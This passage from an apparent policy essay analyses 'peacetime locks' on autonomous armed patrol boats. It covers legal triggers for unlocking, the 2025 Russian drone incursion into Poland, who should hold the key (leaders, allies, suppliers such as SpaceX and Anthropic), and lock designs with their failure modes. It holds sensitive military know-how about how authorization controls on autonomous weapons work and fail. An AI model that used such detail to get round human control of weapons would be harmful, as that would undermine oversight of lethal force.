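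President Obama's administration relied on a narrow reading of "hostilities" in 2011. American forces began striking Libya on 19 March and were still taking part in the campaign when the 60 days ran out in May. On 28 June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the operation did not amount to hostilities under the resolution. He said the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the weapons used were all limited. According to the *New York Times*, the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had both advised the president otherwise.

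The argument returned in 2025, when American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that officials said were carrying drugs. The Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and used this claim to justify killing the people on board. As the 60-day limit approached, the *Washington Post* reported that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had told lawmakers the strikes were not hostilities. An administration official explained that drones carried out most of the strikes and were launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

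The boat strikes suggest that officials who read "hostilities" narrowly to keep Congress out might read it broadly to unlock a weapon. The administration said it was in an armed conflict, which supported its use of force, but denied that it was engaged in hostilities, which would have brought a deadline. The two terms come from different bodies of law, so a lawyer could defend both positions without contradiction. Lawyers could defend convenient readings of a lock's wording in the same way, especially if the people who wanted the weapon unlocked also chose who interpreted the wording.

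The narrow reading could also cause the opposite problem. Koh and the 2025 officials both relied on how little danger American personnel faced, and an uncrewed boat has nobody on board. By this reasoning, a fleet of such boats could sink several warships before its government had to admit to hostilities. A lock that used the same definition would be closed during a real battle.

Congress could provide that any order opening the lock counts as a finding of hostilities and starts the 60-day clock. The political consequences would discourage a president from opening it casually. But he might also leave the boats locked when the fleet needed them, just to avoid a vote.

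### A force declared hostile

Rules of engagement come closer to what an operator needs. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, one of their purposes is to control the move from peacetime to combat. The handbook reprints much of the unclassified text of the standing rules that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005.

According to the handbook, once a force has been declared hostile, a captain may decide whether to attack a ship based on its status (whether it belongs to that force) rather than its conduct. He still may not attack people who have surrendered or are too sick or badly wounded to fight. The power to declare a force hostile is limited, but the handbook does not reproduce the appendix that specifies who holds it.

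This trigger suits the patrol boat's hunting mode best. In that mode, the software searches for a listed class of warship, and a declaration permits attacks on ships based on what they are. Under a self-defence rule, the software would have to determine whether a ship was about to shoot, which is much harder. A declaration can also be limited to one country's navy.

The standing rules ordinarily let American commanders use any lawful weapon available to them. However, the rules also contain "supplemental measures", some of which only the president, the secretary of defence or a regional commander can approve. According to the handbook, these reserved measures generally cover weapons or tactics that are restricted until the senior official permits them. The Pentagon could add the hunting mode to them, which would create a peacetime lock in the written rules without a new procedure.

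The definition of a declared hostile force is weak because it does not require fighting to have started, or even a public announcement. A government could secretly declare a rival's navy hostile in peacetime and let its boats start hunting for targets. The definition also covers civilian and paramilitary forces. A government worried about fishing crews who work for a rival navy could declare them hostile, and its boats would then have to tell those crews' trawlers from ordinary ones nearby. To prevent these abuses, the lock would need a second condition, such as an armed attack that has already happened.

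### A hostile act against the unit

Self-defence is the fastest trigger. The American definition of a hostile act also covers attacks on people and property that the United States has designated for protection, and force that directly impedes the mission of its forces. To identify hostile intent, people at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent, using all the facts they know at the time. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

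These definitions can cover incidents far short of war. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, near the US survey ship operating it. A lawyer could argue that the crew had used force to impede an American mission. Washington protested, and China returned the drone within a week. If the seizure had unlocked every armed boat in the region, the hunting mode would have been available during a dispute that diplomats settled in a few days.

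Either side could also trigger the unlocking deliberately. A commander who wanted the autonomous mode available could send boats close to a rival's coast and wait for someone to ram one. A rival who wanted an excuse to strike could provoke the unlocking and then publicize it.

Under the rules, forces acting in self-defence should give a warning when there is time, use no more force than a decisive response requires, and stop when the threat stops. They may pursue an attacker only while it remains a threat. A lock that followed these limits would open for the boat under attack, letting it use its autonomous modes against its attackers for as long as the attack lasted. It would not permit the boat to search the rest of the strait for ships of the same class.

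This kind of lock still conflicts with the American rules. The *Operational Law Handbook* states that commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units, and that supplemental measures never limit this right. If the navy imposed the lock as a supplemental measure, a captain under attack could claim the right to ignore it. A physical lock would stop him, and the navy could point out that the rules allow only the necessary means "available", which a locked mode is not. But he would have lost a means of defence when he most needed it. The navy could avoid most of this difficulty by leaving missile defence unlocked at all times and never letting a hostile act alone open the hunting mode.

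### The existing rule for naval mines

The law already treats a naval mine differently depending on whether someone has armed it. The American *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* distinguishes armed mines from controllable mines. An armed mine explodes when its preset conditions occur, such as a particular sound or magnetic signature. A controllable mine cannot destroy anything until someone sends it an arming order, which turns it into an armed mine.

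A controllable mine therefore has a lock. In 2014 Chatham House, a London research institute, described how operators can use coded acoustic signals to switch remotely controlled mines off and on again. The 2022 edition of the *Commander's Handbook* gives these rules for peacetime.

| Where | Controllable mines | Armed mines |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own internal waters | Allowed without notice | Allowed without notice |
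| Its own territorial sea and archipelagic waters | Allowed for national security, without notice | Allowed for national security, with international notice; the state must remove or disable them when the threat ends |
| International straits and archipelagic sea lanes | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| Another state's waters | Only with that state's consent | Only with that state's consent |
| International waters | Allowed if they do not unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea | Forbidden before an armed conflict, except under the most demanding requirements of self-defence |

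In international waters, therefore, a state may use armed mines only once an armed conflict has broken out, with a narrow exception for self-defence. A state that uses the exception has to announce where the mines are, keep forces nearby to warn approaching ships, and remove or disable the mines promptly once the danger has passed. A similar rule would let the patrol boat go almost anywhere while locked. The navy could unlock its hunting mode before an armed conflict only if it faced an imminent attack, and it would have to warn shipping and keep a crewed vessel close by. Those duties would be burdensome enough that a government would probably not use the exception casually.

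The comparison has limits. The mine rules mainly protect ships uninvolved in a conflict, and preventing an accidental war is at most a side effect. The boat's owner would also classify it as a vessel, in which case the rules on mines would not bind it unless governments agreed to extend them.

The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, is less useful for peacetime. It covers armed conflicts at sea, so it has no separate rules on when a state may lay controllable or armed mines before a conflict begins. It requires a state to give notice when it lays an armed mine or arms one already in the water, unless the mine can only explode against military targets. Boats that attacked only warships would fit that exception, so a rival navy would have no right to be told that they had become more dangerous.

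Mines have also killed sailors in peacetime without starting a war. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, a strait off Albania, and more than 40 men died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships. The court noted that the 1907 treaty on mines applied only in wartime, and based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity" instead. Albania was a small country that could do little to fight Britain, so the outcome is weak evidence of how two strong navies would act in a crisis. It does show that a government can respond to a lethal attack by an unattended weapon through the courts.

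On land, the Pentagon has considered a trigger well short of war. Its January 2020 landmine policy, summarized in the *Commander's Handbook*, allowed the military to develop barriers that troops could activate remotely when an imminent threat emerged and deactivate when it subsided. This is close to a hostile-intent trigger, and it works best for a stationary weapon that guards something.

### The drones over Poland in September 2025

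On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones began crossing into Poland, a NATO member that was not at war with Russia. Officials described the night in enough detail to work out when each trigger would have opened a peacetime lock. The night did not test such a lock, because fighter aircraft shot down some of the drones on human orders.

Prime Minister Donald Tusk gave parliament many of the times, according to the Polish news site 300Polityka (2025). At 22:06 the military received the first reports of a massive Russian air attack on Ukraine. Commanders raised their forces' readiness and sent two F-35s, two F-16s and several helicopters to the area where they expected trouble. The first drone entered Polish airspace at about 23:30.

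Ukraine's air force reported a likely incursion at around 01:30, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish armed forces report "act of aggression" by Russia and downed drones* (2025). If that was Kyiv time, it was 00:30 in Poland. The Polish Press Agency heard from the military only at 03:59, and the interior ministry said it had delayed public warnings to prevent panic, according to NV's *Poland explains late drone warnings amid Russian drone incursion* (2025). Shortly before 06:00 in Poland, Tusk announced that the operation was continuing and that the operational commander had reported shooting down drones, according to Charter97's *Donald Tusk* (2025).

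The last violation came at about 06:30. Tusk said the last drone fell at 06:45, while General Wiesław Kukuła, the chief of the general staff, said 06:38. Tusk was addressing parliament by 10:17. He reported 19 violations and three confirmed shoot-downs, and announced that Poland was requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which covers threats to a member's security. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives a later count of 21 drones.

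A lock that required a declaration of war would have stayed closed throughout the night of the drone incursion and ever since. Tusk said there was "no reason today to claim that we are in a state of war", according to the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025). The Sejm, the lower house, which normally declares war under the Polish constitution, heard Tusk's account about three and a half hours after the last drone had fallen.

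It is unclear whether the Russian drone incursion into Poland would meet the armed-conflict trigger. MILMAG's *Polish military engaged Russian drones over Poland* (2025) quotes the military's operational command calling it "an act of aggression". In *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, the foreign minister, Sikorski (2025), said that Polish and NATO air forces believed the drones were deliberately aimed at Poland, but also that NATO was not at war. Two days later the Sejm (2025) passed a resolution calling the violation intentional and premeditated.

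If those assessments were right, a lawyer who accepts the lowest threshold could say an armed conflict began at 23:30. But nobody could have been sure at that hour, because individual drones had strayed into Poland before during attacks on Ukraine, and commanders needed time to see that this was different. A lawyer who requires intense fighting would probably say there was no armed conflict, since the drones damaged property but injured nobody. The lock would have opened at 23:30, some time the next day or not at all, depending on the lawyer's interpretation.

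The War Powers Resolution does not apply to Poland, but the results under the American readings of "hostilities" would have differed just as much. On the House committee's 1973 reading, the danger of fighting might have counted as hostilities when commanders sent up their aircraft, before the first drone arrived. On the 1975 reading there were no hostilities, because the drones did not shoot back. Koh's reading is harder to apply, because the pilots faced little danger but the risk of escalation was considerable, as Russia and Belarus were about to start a large military exercise near the border.

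Poland does not seem to have declared Russian forces hostile. In Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones during Russian airstrike* (2025), army chief Kukuła says the pilots had permission in advance to destroy targets "if a threat to Poland arose". Their permission therefore depended on what each drone was doing and could do. Kukuła says commanders concentrated on missiles and drones with warheads and tried not to waste resources on the smallest objects, which were testing the defences.

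If the operational commander had declared every drone that crossed the border hostile, a lock on a drone-hunting weapon could have opened at 23:30, and the weapon might have used its ammunition on decoys. A broader declaration covering Belarusian forces would have been a worse mistake. Many of the drones came from Belarus, but Kukuła said that Belarus had warned Poland they were coming, and that Poland had sent back data on objects heading the other way.

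The hostile-act trigger comes closest to what the Polish military did. The Polish defence ministry says in *Deputy Prime Minister W. Kosiniak-Kamysz* (2025) that the operational commander decided to use weapons and that his forces shot down potentially threatening drones "preemptively". In rules-of-engagement terms, he was responding to hostile intent. A lock with this trigger would have opened separately for each threatening drone, first at some point between 23:30 and shortly before 06:00. According to Kukuła, the politicians in the operations centre "did not interfere", so a lock that needed their consent would have added a step to the procedure.

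Even this trigger raises the question of who was under attack. Dutch and Polish jets shot down drones as part of NATO's air defences, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Dutch F-35s shoot down Russian drones over Poland* (2025). The drones threatened Poland, but not necessarily the Dutch aircraft. Under the American standing rules, defending another country's forces or citizens is collective self-defence, which only the president or the secretary of defence may authorize. An American weapon that unlocked only when someone attacked its own unit would have stayed locked while drones flew past it towards a Polish town, unless one of those two officials had given permission beforehand.

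A self-defence unlock for the Polish incursion would have covered only weapons that shoot down drones over Poland, and only until the last drone fell. It would not have allowed an armed boat in the Baltic to start hunting Russian warships. A lock that opened for any armed conflict with Russia might have allowed that too, if a government lawyer had decided at 23:30 that such a conflict had begun.

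## Who may open it

Somebody has to recognize that a trigger has occurred and consent to opening the lock. The people who can see what is happening around the boat usually have no authority to start a war, and those best placed to judge what the decision means for the country are usually far away.

### From the head of government to the operator

A head of government has the strongest claim to hold the key to the hunting mode, because opening it comes close to deciding to go to war, and voters can remove a leader who decides badly. But the fleet has to be able to reach that leader. On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Reagan, who went into surgery while Vice President Bush was flying back from Texas in an aircraft without a secure voice line. If the lock had needed either man's consent, it might have stayed closed for much of the afternoon.

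The decision must also be passed back down the chain of command. The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) describes a case where this went badly. Some time between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners, the last of which had already crashed. The message reached the air-defence headquarters in New York state at 10:31, but officers there did not pass it to their pilots because they were unsure what the pilots should do. Other fighters then took off from a base near Washington under "weapons free", after the Secret Service had contacted their unit outside the normal chain of command. The president and vice president told the commission that they had not known about those fighters.

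A defence minister is easier to reach and probably understands better what the autonomous mode does. In a parliamentary system the minister also answers to the legislature. However, the minister reads the same intelligence as the generals who are asking for the key, and often works in the same building, so a single missile or false report could affect them all. In Germany the defence minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, but command passes to the chancellor once the country formally enters a "state of defence". A German lock that named only the minister would then have the wrong key holder.

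A theatre commander, who runs the forces in a whole region, can see whether three incidents in one night are part of the same attack. The commander's staff is on duty at all hours, but an enemy would probably strike the headquarters early. A theatre commander also has a campaign to win and may regard political restraint as an obstacle. General Douglas MacArthur publicly called for extending the Korean War into China, and President Truman dismissed him in April 1951. A president can dismiss a general who argues for a wider war, but dismissal comes too late if the general has already unlocked the boats.

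The captain of a ship or the commander of a missile battery can decide within seconds, with the radar picture in front of him, and may face a court martial if he is wrong. But he sees only one patch of sea, and his own crew may be about to die. He is therefore a good key holder for missile defence but a poor one for the hunting mode. The patrol boat has no captain on board. Its nearest equivalent is an officer ashore or on another ship, who sees the scene only through a radio link that an enemy would jam.

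Giving the key to the operator causes the least delay, but one junior person then authorizes and activates the autonomous modes in a single act, so the lock adds no separate check.

Who should hold the key depends on the mode. A navy could let captains unlock missile defence but reserve the hunting mode for the head of government, with the defence minister as deputy. Deveraux prefers commanders in the field, but he is concerned with winning battles after a war has begun, when the argument for a distant key holder is much weaker.

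### The always/never problem

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, argued in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control of American nuclear weapons, that leaders want a nuclear weapon that always works when they order its use and never works when they have not. Most measures that help with one aim hurt the other. An additional code makes an unauthorized launch harder but also adds a way for a valid order to fail. Feaver calls control "assertive" when civilian leaders hold the weapons tightly, which favours "never", and "delegative" when they give the armed forces custody and discretion, which favours "always".

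Truman began with very assertive control. In July 1948 he refused the military's request for custody of the atomic bombs, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The bombs stayed with the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that in effect held the key from outside the chain of command. As American planners came to expect less warning of a Soviet attack, they worried that a handover would take too long, and during the 1950s most of the stockpile moved into military hands. A civilian agency that held the key to the patrol boats would come under the same pressure as soon as planners expected a war to start without warning.

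A peacetime lock is meant to ease the conflict by giving "never" priority until hostilities begin and "always" priority afterwards. This works only if the key holder opens the lock at about the right moment.

A boat that fires without authority might sink a ship, but a nuclear weapon might destroy a city, so a navy need not insist on "never" quite as strictly for its boats. It can also tolerate more failures of "always", since a fleet of 200 boats can still fight if ten of them do not unlock. However, if all 200 depend on the same key holder and the same radio network, they may all fail to unlock together.

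### Permission given in advance

A government can avoid some of the delay through pre-delegation, permitting a lower commander to act under stated conditions. President Eisenhower did this with nuclear weapons, approving a general authorization on 22 May 1957. His officials worked out the detailed instructions for senior commanders over the next two years. The commanders could use nuclear weapons against certain attacks on the United States or its forces if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or his successor.

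Eisenhower worried that somebody further down the chain of command would do something foolish, and he wanted the instructions worded strictly to prevent it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach him might still start a nuclear war on his own initiative, even if the only problem was a fault on the line. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force.

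A government could write similar instructions for the patrol boats. The fleet commander might be allowed to open the lock without permission if an enemy had attacked a ship and the capital had not answered for 15 minutes. The capital's silence is a weak condition on its own, because jamming, a storm or a broken antenna could cause it. Requiring an attack as well helps, though a collision at night during a communications failure might appear to meet both conditions. The capital also might not know that the commander had opened the lock, and diplomats could be offering a truce while the boats were already searching for enemy ships.

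The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The published histories rely heavily on interviews with people who worked on it, and they differ on some details. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Perimeter entered service in 1985 and normally lay dormant. It worked in roughly these steps:

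1. Senior leaders switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Its sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
3. It checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

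Hoffman reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version, without the officers, and that the Soviet leadership rejected it. The nickname "dead hand" fits that version better than Perimeter as built, which required leaders to turn a key in advance, a machine to check physical conditions, and officers to make the final decision, probably with no one left to consult.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made leaders less hasty. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, because retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. This is also the best argument for pre-delegation in a peacetime lock. A prime minister who knows that the boats can unlock after the capital has been destroyed has less reason to unlock them at the first alarming report.

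The comparison is weakest at the second step. A nuclear explosion is hard to fake or mistake for anything else. In a disputed strait, the evidence would be a missing ship, a damaged cable or a burst of jamming, any of which could have an innocent cause. A machine checking for these would be far less trustworthy than Perimeter's sensors, so the boats would need a person at that step as well as at the fourth.

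### Splitting the key

A government can also require several people to consent. Suppose that the fleet can reach each key holder in time with probability 0.9, and that each holder is compromised with probability 0.01, meaning that someone has stolen the holder's code or that the holder would consent without good reason. If all these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Consent needed | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that enough are compromised to open the lock |
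|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Both of two holders | 0.81 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three holders | 0.972 | About 0.0003 |

If two holders must both agree, the chances multiply, so a wrongful opening becomes a hundred times less likely, but the lock stays closed in almost one real emergency in five. If any two of three holders are enough, the fleet can open the lock when it reaches exactly two of them (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243) or all three (0.9³ = 0.729), for a total chance of 0.972. The chance that at least two of the three are compromised is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.000298.

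A lock that needs any two of three holders is therefore more likely than a lock with a single holder both to open when it should and to stay shut when it should. But the government has to train, protect and stay in touch with three people, and the fleet has to wait until two of them have answered.

A holder who is reached may still fail to recognize a real attack. If each holder has a 90% chance of being reached and, once reached, a 90% chance of recognizing the attack, then each consents with probability 81%. A lock that requires two of three holders would then open in about 90.5% of real emergencies, and one that requires both of two holders would open in only 65.6%.

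The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the holders become unreachable independently, when in a crisis the same cyberattack may cut off both the minister and the admiral. If the three holders always become unreachable together, the chance of reaching two of them falls from 0.972 to 0.9, the same as the chance of reaching a single holder.

A shared mistake raises the risk even more. Suppose a false report of an attack has a 1 in 200 chance of reaching and convincing all three holders. The chance of a wrongful opening then rises from about 0.0003 to about 0.0053, nearly 18 times as high, even though nobody has stolen a code or acted in bad faith. Most of that risk comes from the false report, so adding a fourth or fifth holder who reads the same report would barely reduce it.

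An incident during the Cuban missile crisis had both problems. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were dropping small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The crew had no contact with Moscow, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. According to a later account by Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer whose agreement he is said to have needed, helped to calm him. Historians dispute parts of this story. If it is right, a second key holder prevented a disaster despite being under the same conditions as the captain. But those shared conditions could have led both men to the same mistake, so the chance of both being wrong can't be calculated by multiplying their separate error rates.

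To make the holders more independent, a government could put them in different cities, with separate communications and different advisers. At least one could have the job of looking for an innocent explanation. Engineers can use coded devices to require consent from more than one holder, but no device can detect whether the holders consented because of the same mistake.

### Allies as key holders

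An ally has good reason to want a key if the boats operate from its harbours, since the other side may retaliate against those harbours. Britain and the United States had an arrangement of this kind for the 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that the Royal Air Force operated in eastern England from 1959 to 1963, and neither government could fire them without the other. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead by turning a switch from "peace" to "war".

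The country that owns the boats and the country that hosts them must both agree to unlock them. This two-of-two rule makes a wrongful launch much less likely and a needed one more likely to fail. The two countries are more independent than two ministers in one cabinet, because they have different interests and answer to different voters. For the same reason, they may disagree about whether a war has begun. A host country that hoped to stay out of the fighting could keep the boats locked while their owner was losing ships.

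A second key can also be a formal rule with little to enforce it physically. In December 1960 members of the US Congress toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft standing ready with American nuclear bombs. The physicist Harold Agnew, who travelled with them, said that a single young sentry with a rifle was guarding the weapons at one base. The United States officially had custody of the bombs, but the allied pilots could probably have taken off with them. The visit helped persuade the US government to fit its weapons with coded locks.

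Governments sometimes prefer a promise to a physical key. When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, Margaret Thatcher's government chose not to pay for a dual-key system. It relied on an understanding from the early 1950s that the two governments would jointly decide whether to use the bases in an emergency. A promise is cheaper and adds no equipment that might fail, but the ally has to trust the other government to ask in a crisis.

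### Suppliers as key holders

A company can become a key holder without any government choosing it. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive uncrewed boats towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, steering them through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink did not work near the Crimean coast. Musk has said that Ukraine urgently asked him to activate it there and that he refused because he thought SpaceX would be complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched the service off, but later corrected this. In both versions, Musk decided during the operation whether Ukraine's boats could attack.

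The Pentagon accused the AI company Anthropic of wanting a similar power. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Amodei said that frontier AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

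Much of the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned a hypothetical missile attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them. People familiar with the administration's view say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

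Pentagon officials have given several versions of the conversation. A defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) said it took place in January and that the weapon discussed was an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official paraphrased Amodei as saying that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Michael gave the date as 4 December in a court declaration, and said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to request an exception.

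Michael gave a less dramatic account on a podcast. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described a Chinese missile that left only 90 seconds to respond, and said Anthropic offered him an exception for it, then another when he asked about a drone swarm. He concluded that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years.

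The podcast account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic insisted on a telephone call during an attack, although the company's position may have changed during three months of talks. The difference between the two versions is decisive for a peacetime lock, because a call to a company is useless when there are 90 seconds to respond, whereas an exception agreed beforehand causes no delay. Michael's objection to a growing list of exceptions is more serious, and it applies equally to a lock that a government designs for itself. The government would have to decide years ahead which modes should stay available in peacetime.

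Two courts have considered how much control Anthropic had over the military's use of its models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. She ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company by labelling it a supply chain risk.

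On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse certain tasks. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and can supply updates.

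Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely.

The two rulings suggest that a supplier might control the lock at different stages. Musk could restrict Starlink remotely, but Anthropic evidently could not keep a delivered model locked that way. It could, however, influence which tasks the next model would refuse. A navy that buys software for its boats should therefore test each version for refusals, both locked and unlocked, before relying on the autonomous mode.

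Anthropic's restriction would have applied in wartime too, so it was not a peacetime lock. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of large language models. He considered the dispute needless because, he said, the Pentagon was neither using the models to run such weapons nor discussing it. The disagreement was about who would decide in future. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its competitors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. A supplier is entitled to refuse a sale, but it makes a poor key holder once the weapon is in service, because it is not accountable to voters and usually lacks the secret intelligence needed to judge whether a war has started.

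For a country that buys its weapons abroad, the supplier's government may matter more than the company. Phil Tinline wrote about British dependence on American technology for Chatham House in September 2026, but the worry dates back to at least 2016. That year, in *Under Trump, UK Should Reconsider Dependence on US Defense Tech, Says Analyst*, an analyst at RUSI, a London defence institute, asked whether the risks of relying on American "black-box software" were still acceptable. More recently, *From reliance to dependence*, from the European think tank ECFR, criticized a British defence review for showing no sign that Britain needed discreet insurance against being abandoned by the United States.

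Britain's nuclear force has this kind of dependence. The British government says it can fire its Trident missiles without American permission. But the missiles come from a shared stock that the United States maintains, and the Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, estimated in 2014 that without American co-operation the force would probably last for months rather than years. An imported patrol boat could be in a similar position. Its owner might open the lock freely on the first day of a war, but if the foreign supplier stopped sending updates, by the third month the software might no longer recognize enemy ships that had been repainted or modified.

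### Asking the legislature

The deeper problem with the Anthropic dispute, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication quoted by Albergotti, was that a defence secretary and a company were bargaining over such rules when Congress should have been setting them. A legislature could set the terms of a peacetime lock in advance by naming the key holders and the modes that need their consent. This would take no time during a crisis and would make it harder for one minister to cancel the lock quietly.

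A stronger rule would require legislators to consent each time, on the grounds that unlocking a fleet's hunting mode may commit the country to a war that elected representatives have not debated. A similar rule has been proposed for nuclear weapons. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war, but Congress has not passed it.

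The obvious objection to requiring legislators' approval is that it may take too long, and an enemy could attack when they are on holiday or asleep. In Germany, parliament normally has to approve a state of defence by a two-thirds majority, but if an armed attack is under way and the authorities cannot decide at once, the constitution treats the state of defence as having begun with the attack. For military operations abroad, the government may act before parliament approves if danger is imminent, but it must then seek approval without delay and end the operation if parliament refuses.

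The rule for operations abroad would suit a peacetime lock better than the constitutional rule. The head of government could open the lock immediately, and it would close again unless the legislature approved within a few days. But boats can sink many ships in a few days, and legislators rarely vote to restrain a fleet that is already fighting. Under the constitutional rule, the mode would become available without any decision, so the lock could open because someone wrongly believed an attack had begun.

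Requiring notification would constrain the executive less. A law could require the key holder to inform the legislature within 48 hours, the same deadline as in the War Powers Resolution, or to tell a few leading members in secret. A leader who has to explain the decision within two days may take more care over it, but could still make a bad one.

Legislators are also less independent than they look, so requiring their vote protects better against a reckless leader than against a false report. In October 2002 Congress authorized the invasion of Iraq by large majorities, after the administration had presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. Involving hundreds of legislators did not correct the error, because most of them relied on the same agencies as the administration.

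### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Nothing published so far gives the new American command for autonomous weapons the authority to open the lock. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, it will build autonomous and robotic capabilities and provide them to the rest of the armed forces. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes his description of its "service-like authorities", which suggests that it will equip and train forces more than decide when they fight.

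The command is still a plan. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law but has to notify Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Some of the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Pentagon office for unmanned systems, which handles investment, buying and rapid testing, is preparing the command. A separate task force handles operational testing, training and deployment.

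Unless the final orders differ, a regional commander would therefore run the patrol boats in a crisis, under the president and the secretary of defence, and any of those three could hold the key. The new command might still shape their decision by influencing the boats' factory settings, how crews train, and whether a lock exists at all. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would give authority over operational testing to a similar command, so the organization that supplied the boats would also help to judge whether their locks worked.

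The autonomous command could later run operations itself. US Special Operations Command mainly prepares forces for regional commanders, but the president or the secretary of defence can direct it to run an operation. If they could direct the autonomous command to do the same, one officer might be responsible for building the boats, commanding them and asking for their autonomous modes to be unlocked. Someone else should then decide whether to consent.

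## How the lock works in hardware and software

The lock, in or around the boat, has to keep the hunting mode unavailable until the keyholder consents. It has to block unauthorized activation by an operator, false orders from outsiders, and accidental activation by software. Stronger designs block more of these, but they need more equipment and add ways for an authorized unlocking to fail.

### Six designs, from weakest to strongest

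| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Deliberate use by crews who understand and obey it | Disobedience, confusion, a slip at the console, a software fault |
| Menu setting | Activation by a careless touch | Anyone at the console can change it, and a restart or update may reset it |
| Password | Use by people who do not know it | Crews share it or choose a weak one; a software fault |
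| Signed authorization that the weapon checks | Forged or altered orders | A stolen signing key, a genuine order given in error, a fault in the checking program |
| Separate circuit that withholds firing power | Firing while the power is off, even if the main computer fails | An attack on the wrong target while the power is on; a broken part that keeps the power off |
| Autonomous software not loaded until needed | Use of the mode by accident, by the crew or by a captor | A faulty or untested version, or no way to deliver it once war starts |

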